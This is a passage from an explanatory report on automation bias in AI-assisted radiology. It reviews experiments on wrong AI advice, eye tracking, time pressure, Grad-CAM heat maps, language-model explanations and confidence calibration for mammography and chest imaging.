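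The radiologists checked the AI well, but this task may be easy to check. Fresh blood usually appears bright on CT, whereas an early breast cancer can be faint even when someone looks straight at it. Also, if both the AI and the radiologists overlooked a bleed, it would count as a miss only if the study's reference reading had found it.

### What experience protects against

More experienced readers are usually better at resisting wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the wider medical literature, includes 13 studies that distinguished right from wrong advice. In those that examined expertise or confidence, experts and people with more confidence in their own judgement were less likely to follow the wrong advice.

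The experience that matters seems to be with the particular kind of scan. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), the moderately experienced readers in Cologne averaged 5.4 years of experience, about twice the inexperienced group's 2.8. But they had read mammograms for little more than a year, and when the advice was wrong they scored only five points higher than the inexperienced group. The senior residents who resisted the language model's estimates had all trained specifically in breast imaging.

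Inexperienced readers also have more to gain. The residents who accepted the false aneurysm marks also found every real aneurysm once they had the software. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes the same pattern across other studies, in which correct alerts helped junior doctors most and wrong ones harmed them most. A hospital that barred trainees from using AI would protect the readers who are most easily misled, but those readers would also lose the largest improvement in detection. Supervision by a senior radiologist could keep some of the benefit, as long as the supervisor looks at the scan as well as the trainee's report.

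Resisting AI advice can also cause errors when the advice is correct. In an endoscopy experiment, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were more likely than others to change to a wrong answer. The experts stayed more confident than the non-experts whether the AI was right or wrong, so this kind of confidence protects a reader from bad advice but does not help them recognise good advice.

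The evidence that expertise protects readers from wrong AI findings is limited. It comes from three neuroradiologists and ten senior residents, and the accuracy of the five very experienced readers in Cologne still fell by 37 percentage points.

### Why the experiments may exaggerate the harm

Wrong advice is much more common in these experiments than in practice. The AI's advice was wrong for a quarter of the cases in the chest X-ray experiment, 30% of the test cases in Cologne, and half of the residents' assessments. In a heat-map experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the investigators altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. For real chest X-ray software, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* cites typical error rates of 13 misses per 100 abnormal scans and 11 false alarms per 100 normal ones. At these rates, a radiologist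 would get wrong advice less than half as often as the Cologne readers did.

That argument holds for the AI's output as a whole, but not for its flags. In the screening example from the previous section, nine in ten flags are false, which is a higher share than in any of these experiments. Radiologists in screening get plenty of practice at rejecting false flags, but they almost never get to practice catching findings the AI missed.

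Participants also had fewer ways to check a suggestion than a hospital radiologist, who can open the patient's earlier scans, look up the medical record or ask a colleague. In some screening programmes, a second reader can also overturn the result. Gaube and colleagues told their participants to expect eight cases to take 10 to 15 minutes and offered entry in a raffle as payment, and no patient could come to harm. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the size of the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. People who are responsible for a real diagnosis may well check more carefully than these participants did.

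Experiments that record the reader's own answer first have found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, both overall and among students. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting only correct answers that participants abandoned for the AI's wrong one. These figures measure harm directly, unlike the Cologne gap. But committing to an answer first may have protected the participants, so the figures can't simply replace the Cologne results for radiologists who see the AI output from the start.

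Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses. They show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but they are weak evidence of how many patients it harms.

### Why they may understate it

A high error rate also gives readers more chances to notice the AI's mistakes and become suspicious. The residents' median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 when its estimates were right and 2 when they were wrong, so many of the residents had noticed a problem. In a hospital, a radiologist may see hundreds of correct outputs between serious errors. In the cockpit experiments described earlier, monitoring deteriorated within 20 minutes when a system's reliability stayed constant. Ten correct suggestions at the start of a session only weakly reproduce the experience of using a reliable system for a year.

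The AI's errors matter most when it misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a Nottingham study that planted false-negative suggestions. Readers' median sensitivity for the affected cancers was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that 14 of the 60 mammograms in the test set showed cancers with a false-negative suggestion. Such cancers are far rarer in real screening, so the prevalence effect could lower readers' sensitivity further.

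Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. An investigator can attach a wrong suggestion to a scan with obvious signs of disease, whereas real software is more likely to fail when the signs are faint. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues note that radiologists spot an algorithm's mistakes more easily when the image is clear. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful when the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook it anyway.

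AI can change a radiologist's confidence without changing the answer, and accuracy scores don't measure that effect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe a study in which ten residents graded mammograms before and after seeing AI output. The residents changed their grade in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. When only their confidence changed, they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time. The paper suggests that such changes may reflect passive reassurance. A radiologist who has become more certain of a wrong grade has less reason to ask a colleague or reopen the scan, so the error is more likely to reach the patient.

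A hospital can adjust for the inflated error rates in these experiments by substituting the rates of its own software. A single session of 40 or 60 cases also cannot reproduce the trust that grows over months of use, and the hospital has no comparable way to correct for that.

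## Eye tracking, reading times and time pressure

Accuracy scores show that readers find fewer cancers when the AI has missed them, but not why. One reader might never look at the tumour, while another might look at it and decide it is harmless because the software left it unmarked. Slowing down would help the first reader, but not necessarily the second. Eye-tracking experiments can help tell these cases apart, and also record how long each reading takes.

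### What an eye tracker records

RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a typical eye tracker, a small device in front of the screen with two infrared lights and a camera. The lights illuminate the reader's eyes, the camera captures the reflections, and software calculates where on the screen the reader is looking.

A reader's eyes pause on one point of an image and then jump to another. *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion* calls the pauses fixations and the jumps saccades. Researchers use the fixations to work out how soon the reader's eyes reached a tumour, how long they stayed on it, and how much of the image they covered.

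Radiologists can look at a tumour without recognising it. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, a review of research on chest imaging, readers had looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed on X-rays. Investigators therefore distinguish search errors, in which the eyes never reach the disease, from recognition errors, in which they pass over it too briefly, and decision errors, in which the reader examines it and judges it harmless. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) point out in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* that eye tracking can't show how the reader reached that judgement, which also depends on memory and problem-solving.

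People also see things they aren't looking at directly, so any figure for coverage depends on how wide a circle around each fixation the investigators count as seen. These measures work better for a single tumour than for disease spread throughout the lungs, according to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*. They are also less established for CT and MRI. Wu and Wolfe (2019) wrote in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that little was known about how radiologists search through stacks of slices. The eye-tracking experiments with AI described below all used mammograms or chest X-rays.

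### Ten readers and the cancers the AI missed

The Nottingham study from the previous section, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), combined eye tracking with real software errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they assessed the same 60 with a commercial product that outlined every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

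The investigators chose cases on which the software often failed. It had missed the cancer in 14 mammograms and marked something harmless in another 14. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and left the mammograms of 6 healthy women unmarked. This avoids one weakness of experiments with invented advice, because the missed cancers were ones that are hard for real software to detect.

Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so the typical reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers alone but only five or six with the software's help. These rates are almost the same as the 70% and 40% assumed for a heavily biased reader in the earlier invented screening example, which makes those assumptions plausible.

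The readers' eye movements changed much less. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. Hall quotes the team's explanation that readers searched less and paused less often when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so overlooked the tumour. That may explain some of the misses, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections unless the missing fixations were mostly on the tumours. Some readers probably looked at a tumour and dismissed it. The measure is also incomplete, because one fixation roughly every two seconds, lasting about half a second, accounts for only a quarter of the reading time.

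The readers did better with AI on the 14 false alarms. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of these healthy women without AI and five or six with it. The average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the team's abstract reports them for the false alarms, and Hall quotes the team describing a more superficial review of false marks.

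The low threshold may explain why even wrong marks made readers more accurate. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the software had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, and only two did with it. A score of 10 may have reassured readers about a spot that already worried them.

All ten readers worked without AI first and with it second. In the second round they recalled fewer women with missed cancers and fewer women with false alarms, but this might also have happened if they had become more reluctant to recall anyone, for instance because they half remembered the cases. The eye-tracking data give some evidence against this, since the readers' fixations changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. Starting half the readers with AI would have separated the effect of AI from the effect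 of order.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 14 cases in each group, one case changes a reader's score by seven points. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. The readers also had little experience with AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns that readers who are used to an AI performing well may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Regular users could therefore be more vulnerable than the ten readers in Nottingham.

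### How long a mammogram takes

With AI, the Nottingham readers took a median of 25 seconds when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more regions. Mammograms with many marks probably have more to examine closely anyway, so the marks may not have caused the whole difference. Earlier studies of British screening readers, cited in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, found 35 and 76 seconds per mammogram. Unlike turnaround figures, these times don't include waiting.

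Taib and colleagues advise AI vendors to set their thresholds so that the software misses as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. But they also warn against adding marks, because reading times were longer when there were more of them. If every mammogram took 34 seconds to read instead of 25, reading 10,000 of them would take 94 hours instead of 69. A given product can find more cancers only by lowering its threshold and marking more regions, so achieving both aims would require more accurate software.

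### Searching less and finding more

A larger experiment from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands had a more encouraging result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists from ten institutions read 150 screening mammograms with and without AI. Half the women had breast cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
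|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the tumour | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |

The improvement in overall accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the team as saying that radiologists with AI examined the images "less comprehensively". They still detected cancer more accurately because they spent more of their time on the relevant areas.

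Without AI, radiologists covered only 11.1% of the breast by this measure and still found most of the cancers, so they must have taken in much of the image without looking at it directly. The drop to 9.5% with AI is evidence that they searched differently, but it doesn't show how much of the breast they didn't see.

Both experiments fit the same explanation. Suppose a radiologist spends 30 seconds on each mammogram, and a mark makes them look at one spot for an extra second. If the spot is a cancer, they are more likely to recognise it, and they lose little by spending less time on the healthy tissue around it. If the spot is harmless and the cancer is elsewhere, the extra second leaves them less time to look where the cancer is. If there are no marks, they have less reason to linger anywhere.

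The average result depends on how often the AI is right, as in the invented screening example. The Radboud figures are averages over all 150 cases, which were read with very accurate software. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the AI alone outperformed the radiologists who used it. The 39% from Nottingham comes only from cancers the AI missed, so the same radiologist could produce both results.

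The display may also have limited the narrowing. The Radboud software showed an overall risk category for the examination, but radiologists had to click a button to see the marks. They took about as long to reach the tumour with AI (3.8 seconds) as without it (3.4 seconds). Gommers and colleagues think this is because the radiologists began with their usual search and concentrated on the marked regions only after clicking.

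The benefit may not carry over to ordinary screening. The radiologists couldn't consult earlier mammograms, and because half the cases contained cancer, they had good reason to keep searching. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Jeremy Wolfe, who ran the experiments on rare targets described earlier, called for a test at realistic prevalence. Gommers told RSNA that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. In screening, nearly all cases are normal, and a shorter search is most likely to miss the few cancers that get a low score.

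### The fastest reader copied the boxes

AI marks can widen a radiologist's search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. The boxes came from a simulated system, and the investigators told the readers it had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the readers looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

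Knowing that the system missed one nodule in five may have encouraged the readers to keep looking. Session order could also have contributed, since all three used the boxes first and read without them at least two weeks later, when they may have worked faster because they knew the task.

The readers differed greatly, which the averages do not show. The table gives median times and coverage for correctly marked nodules, then results for X-rays where the boxes were wrong.

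| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time with boxes | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Share of the lungs covered with boxes | 86% | 53% | 74% |
| Correct on 12 X-rays with an unmarked nodule, without boxes | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| The same X-rays, with the boxes switched on | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Correct on 12 healthy X-rays with a false box, without boxes | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| The same X-rays, with the boxes switched on | 11 | 2 | 10 |

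Radiologist 2 read much faster than the others, covered the least of the lungs and was by far the most easily misled. With boxes, this reader's sensitivity was 80.8% and specificity was 81.7%, almost exactly the same as the system's. Radiologist 2 had evidently stopped checking in most cases.

Copying still improved this reader's overall results, because specificity without the boxes was only 63.3%. A department that looked only at totals would see a fast radiologist who had become more accurate. Data from one reader can't show that speed leads to copying, especially since Radiologist 2 was also the fastest without boxes. But reading times and agreement with the AI are easy to record, and it would be worth reviewing the work of a radiologist who reads unusually fast and almost never disagrees with the software.

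### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

At the Technical University of Munich, Lemke and colleagues tested whether commercial AI saves time on chest X-rays. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients. Each radiologist read them once without AI and once with each of four products, with two weeks between sessions.

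Three of the five radiologists read significantly faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, which would be about 10 to 28 minutes over 100 cases. Four of the five felt more confident. None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, accuracy fell in several pairings of radiologist and product because the radiologist reported more false findings.

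Because this experiment used consecutive patients, it is closer to everyday work than a test set full of selected errors. It suggests that AI can save some radiologists time without a general loss of accuracy. However, some also asked senior colleagues for advice less often when using certain products, which saves time but removes a check on their errors.

The Munich radiologists chose their own pace, so their results don't show what happens when a radiologist has too little time. We also can't assume that drafted reports would save the same amount of time, because radiologists have to check the sentences as well as the images.

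### Reading against a countdown

Direct evidence on time pressure comes from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, an online experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown.

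The investigators counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. Participants abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 7% of answers (19 of 280) both with and without the countdown, so time pressure didn't make this automation bias more frequent.

The countdown did seem to make the resulting errors larger. In those cases, participants' estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

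A related result is better supported because it draws on nearly all the answers. The investigators measured how far participants moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase, which means that experts under time pressure gave more weight to the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

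On average this helped them. Without AI, the countdown raised their mean error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, it raised the error from 11.7 to 12.2, so hurried experts with AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. But AI didn't improve accuracy in the same way on the 25% cut-off, which matters for choosing the test. Participants changed 38 correct answers to match the AI's wrong ones and corrected only 29 of their own errors by following it.

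Radiology appears to have no equivalent experiment, in which readers get both correct and incorrect AI advice, with and without a time limit. The pathology result may not apply to radiology. Estimating a percentage lets people move part of the way towards the AI's answer, whereas a radiologist usually has to decide whether to report a finding. Hospital doctors also rarely face a countdown for each image. Their pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting, so they can rush easy cases and spend longer on hard ones. In earlier research outside medicine, some experiments found that people rely more on automation when hurried, and others found that they rely on it less.

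### Workload, fatigue and interruptions

Radiology does have evidence on hurried reading without AI. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that reading twice as fast raises the risk of overlooking a finding by 25%. At that speed, a radiologist who normally misses 12 cancers in 100 would miss 15. The paper also reports a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, or less than 12 minutes per scan, including interruptions.

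Tired radiologists probably make more mistakes too. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* cites studies that found more errors in reports from night shifts, especially after midnight. Night shifts also have more emergencies and fewer senior colleagues to ask, so fatigue may not account for all of those errors.

None of this shows how tired radiologists respond to AI. They might depend on it more, as the hurried pathologists did, but they might also benefit more, since correct marks would point them to findings they might otherwise overlook. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Pesapane writes, "Fatigue announces itself; automation bias does not." He wants trainees to learn to notice when they are reading faster. The Nottingham results suggest that this won't be enough, because a reader can miss far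 more cancers with hardly any change in how their eyes move.

Interruptions may make it even harder to search the whole image. According to the oncology imaging review, they can come every 4 to 12 minutes. At that rate, a radiologist who spends 30 seconds on each mammogram is interrupted once every 8 to 24 mammograms, while one reading a long CT scan may have to stop partway through. When they return, the AI's marks are still on the screen, but nothing shows which unmarked areas they have already searched.

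## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and reading order

An outline or a score comes without reasons, so developers have tried to make checking easier by adding heat maps, written explanations and confidence levels. Some researchers also want radiologists to read the scan before they see any AI output.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heat map

A heat map is a coloured overlay showing which image regions most influenced the AI's output. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) class heat maps as post hoc explanations, which approximate the workings of a network too complex to follow directly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced a widely used method in *Grad-CAM*. The method, also called Grad-CAM, works in five steps.

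1. The network processes the image. Its last pattern-detecting layer produces a stack of small grids, each 14 by 14 cells in the networks they describe. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a spiky edge, appears in each part of the image.
2. The software takes the score to be explained, say the one for cancer, and calculates how much it would change if the value in each cell rose slightly.
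3. It averages these changes over all the cells in a grid, which gives that pattern a single weight.
4. For each position, it multiplies every grid's value by the grid's weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero.
5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network uses only two patterns, spiky edges with a weight of 0.5 and smooth edges with a weight of −0.3. A cell with a value of 4 for spiky edges and 1 for smooth edges scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, so it appears warm on the map. A cell with values of 1 and 3 scores −0.4, which the map sets to zero. That cell looks the same as empty background, even though its smooth edges counted against cancer.

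The map is also coarse. On an X-ray showing an area 35 cm wide, each of the map's 14 columns covers 2.5 cm, which is wider than many lung nodules.

The calculation is the same whether or not the patient has cancer. Selvaraju and colleagues could draw separate maps for "cat" and "dog" from one photograph of both animals. Software can likewise draw a map for "cancer" on a scan of a healthy breast, and the map will highlight whatever raised the score most. If the software scales the colours so that each map's highest value is red, a scan with a score of 3 can look as alarming as one with a score of 93.

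Some methods don't reliably show what influenced the model. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), proposed a test: replace a network's learned settings with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that produces sharper pictures, among the methods that fail this test.

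### Whether a heat map exposes an error

A heat map helps a radiologist judge the AI only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. *PulmoX-Net* reports a clinician review of 100 heat maps from chest X-rays that the software had classified correctly. In 95 of them, the highlighted area fully or partly matched the expected abnormality, but 9 highlighted an artefact, such as a marking unrelated to disease. The review left out wrong classifications, so it can't show whether their heat maps look different.

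Even if they do, the warning may be weak. Suppose the software is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and that strange maps accompany 9% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The chance of an error is then 27% when the map looks strange and 8% when it looks sensible, compared with 10% overall. Of the 100 errors, 70 come with sensible-looking maps.

Heat maps can still help a radiologist find a tumour. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had always seen the images before they got the heat maps, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. The heat maps also missed or poorly highlighted only three to five tumours, so the radiologists had little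 opportunity to be misled.

Most of the 26 medical experts in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* preferred Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, to a rival method, but they were neutral on whether such tools increased their trust in AI. They wanted to know both which area the AI had picked out and why.

### Altered advice in Milan

The most encouraging test of heat maps as a safeguard against wrong AI advice comes from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, European Radiology, 2026). Between March and June 2024, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps.

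According to AuntMinnieEurope, the investigators secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. One category can separate an early repeat scan from a biopsy. Radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision in half of these cases and afterwards in the other half. When it came afterwards, the investigators counted how often radiologists abandoned a correct first reading for the wrong recommendation. The table shows how often the altered advice led to a biased decision.

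| When the AI's recommendation appeared | AI only | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heat maps were associated with about half as many biased decisions. When the advice was shown first, the two least experienced radiologists made biased decisions in 41.7% of altered cases without heat maps and 20.0% with them. The rate for the two most experienced fell from 30.0%, but was still about one in six with heat maps. On mammograms with unaltered advice, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heat maps, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the AI.

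The heat maps may have helped less than the table suggests. All six radiologists saw them in the last session, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had more experience with the AI. When the advice came first, the odds of following wrong advice were 44% lower with heat maps in the study's adjusted analysis, compared with 62% lower in the raw counts. With only six readers at one hospital, either figure could be far from the effect on other radiologists.

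### A model that had learned the wrong clue

An earlier and much larger trial found no clear benefit from explanations when the AI was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, none of them radiologists, in 13 US states. The participants reviewed short case histories and chest X-rays of patients in acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

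Each participant was assigned two cases to judge without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased model. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations.

| | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

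The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible effect ranges from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A radiologist might have recognised that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. But two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports, so they had little reason to look for signs of bias.

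The two experiments may also disagree partly because their errors arose in different ways. In Milan, the investigators changed the recommendation after the AI had produced it. If they left the heat maps unchanged, the maps still reflected the AI's original recommendation, which was usually better, and a careful reader could notice the conflict. When a real model fails, the heat map and the wrong answer come from the same calculation, so the map is more likely to be consistent with the mistake. The halving of bias in Milan is therefore weak evidence that heat maps would halve it for real errors.

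### When good reasons support a wrong answer

Language models can give their reasons in words, which a radiologist can compare with the image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's answers on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short text and one or more CT or MRI images. One group worked without GPT-4, and the others saw its answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning.

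| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's first choice | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Share of wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |

Only the 12.2-point gain is clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch the model's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list of five, which may have made radiologists less likely to think of anything that wasn't on it. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis.

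Much of the gain seems to have come from other sources. The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted more of its correct answers. Among only the cases where the model's answer and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. The explanations also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 189-word explanation takes 47 seconds, longer than the Radboud radiologists spent on a whole mammogram.

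A study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in August 2026, measured the effect of better explanations. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases with help from one of two models, both of which received the patients' clinical details. GPT-5 also received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first interpreted the cases without help and chose from a list of possible diagnoses.

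Better-argued rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, better-argued rationales would change those figures to about 16% and 42%. For every 100 suggestions from a model that is right 76% of the time, readers would then accept roughly three more correct answers and three more wrong ones. With a less accurate model, the additional wrong answers would outnumber the additional correct ones.

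Two cases together show both effects. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of five readers first chose a different diagnosis, but all five chose correctly after reading the model's well-argued answer. A 50-year-old woman had a tumour of the lining of the lung, which the model misdiagnosed as a synovial sarcoma, a different tumour. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

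Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). This complicates the case for explanations, because less expert readers, who most need help judging the AI, are also the most likely to believe a well-argued but wrong explanation.

AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' descriptions with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. The two set-ups also used different models, so the descriptions may not explain all of the difference. If the descriptions matter, a radiologist has to search the image and write down the findings before the model can help, which leaves the most time-consuming part of the reading unchanged.

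### What a score of 87 means

A confidence score is shorter than an explanation and seems easier to use. Dratsch, who led the Cologne study, suggested in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that showing the probability of each output could help reduce automation bias. But a score of 87 out of 100 may only mean that the scan looks more suspicious than one scored 80, not that the chance of cancer is 87%.

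A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often patients have the disease, so that 87 of every 100 people with a score of 87 have cancer. A score calibrated on one group of patients may be wrong for a group in which cancer is rarer or more common. Suppose a developer calibrates the software on test mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. At a score of 87, there are 87 women with cancer for every 13 without. In the invented screening programme, only 6 in 1,000 women have cancer. If the software scores women with and without cancer as it did in the test, the ratio becomes 87 × 6 to 13 × 994, or 522 to 12,922, and the chance of cancer at a score of 87 is about 4%. In a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, it is 63%.

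A hospital can correct for this with its own results. If 30 of its last 200 patients with scores between 80 and 90 turned out to have cancer, the software could display 15% for that range. Screening programmes would have to wait much longer for reliable numbers, because high scores are rare and some cancers are found only years later.

Calibration also isn't enough to make software useful. A program that gave every woman in the screening example a 0.6% chance of cancer would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help radiologists tell which women are more likely to have cancer.

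Giving radiologists a probability also doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier, AI probabilities didn't improve radiologists' average performance. The Seoul study had more hopeful results. Readers were more likely to end up accepting the language model's correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82), although the effect was weaker among experts. This shows that the model's confidence was informative, but the study didn't compare readers who saw a confidence level with readers who didn't, so it doesn't show that displaying confidence prevents errors.

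### Using AI on only some scans

A probability also doesn't show why the software is uncertain. A 40% estimate might come from a clear image of an ambiguous lump, or from an image so blurred by movement that it contains little usable information. With a separate warning for the second case, the radiologist would know to ignore the estimate. There is little evidence on how such warnings affect radiologists' readings. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, found far more studies on explainability than on uncertainty.

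Software can use an uncertainty measure to hide the AI output where it is likely to do harm. In the invented screening programme, AI stopped helping the reader when its sensitivity fell below about 70%. A tool with 90% sensitivity overall could have 95% sensitivity in six-sevenths of women and only 60% in the rest, perhaps those with very dense breast tissue. Showing its output only for the first group would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. The radiologist would have to know that the output was hidden, because a blank screen would otherwise look like an all-clear.

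Gommers told RSNA in 2025 that the Radboud team was developing ways to predict when AI is uncertain, so that radiologists see AI output only when it is likely to help. The team was also comparing output that appears immediately with output that radiologists have to request. In its eye-tracking experiment, radiologists became more accurate even though they had to click to see the marks, which gives some support to displaying only part of the AI output.

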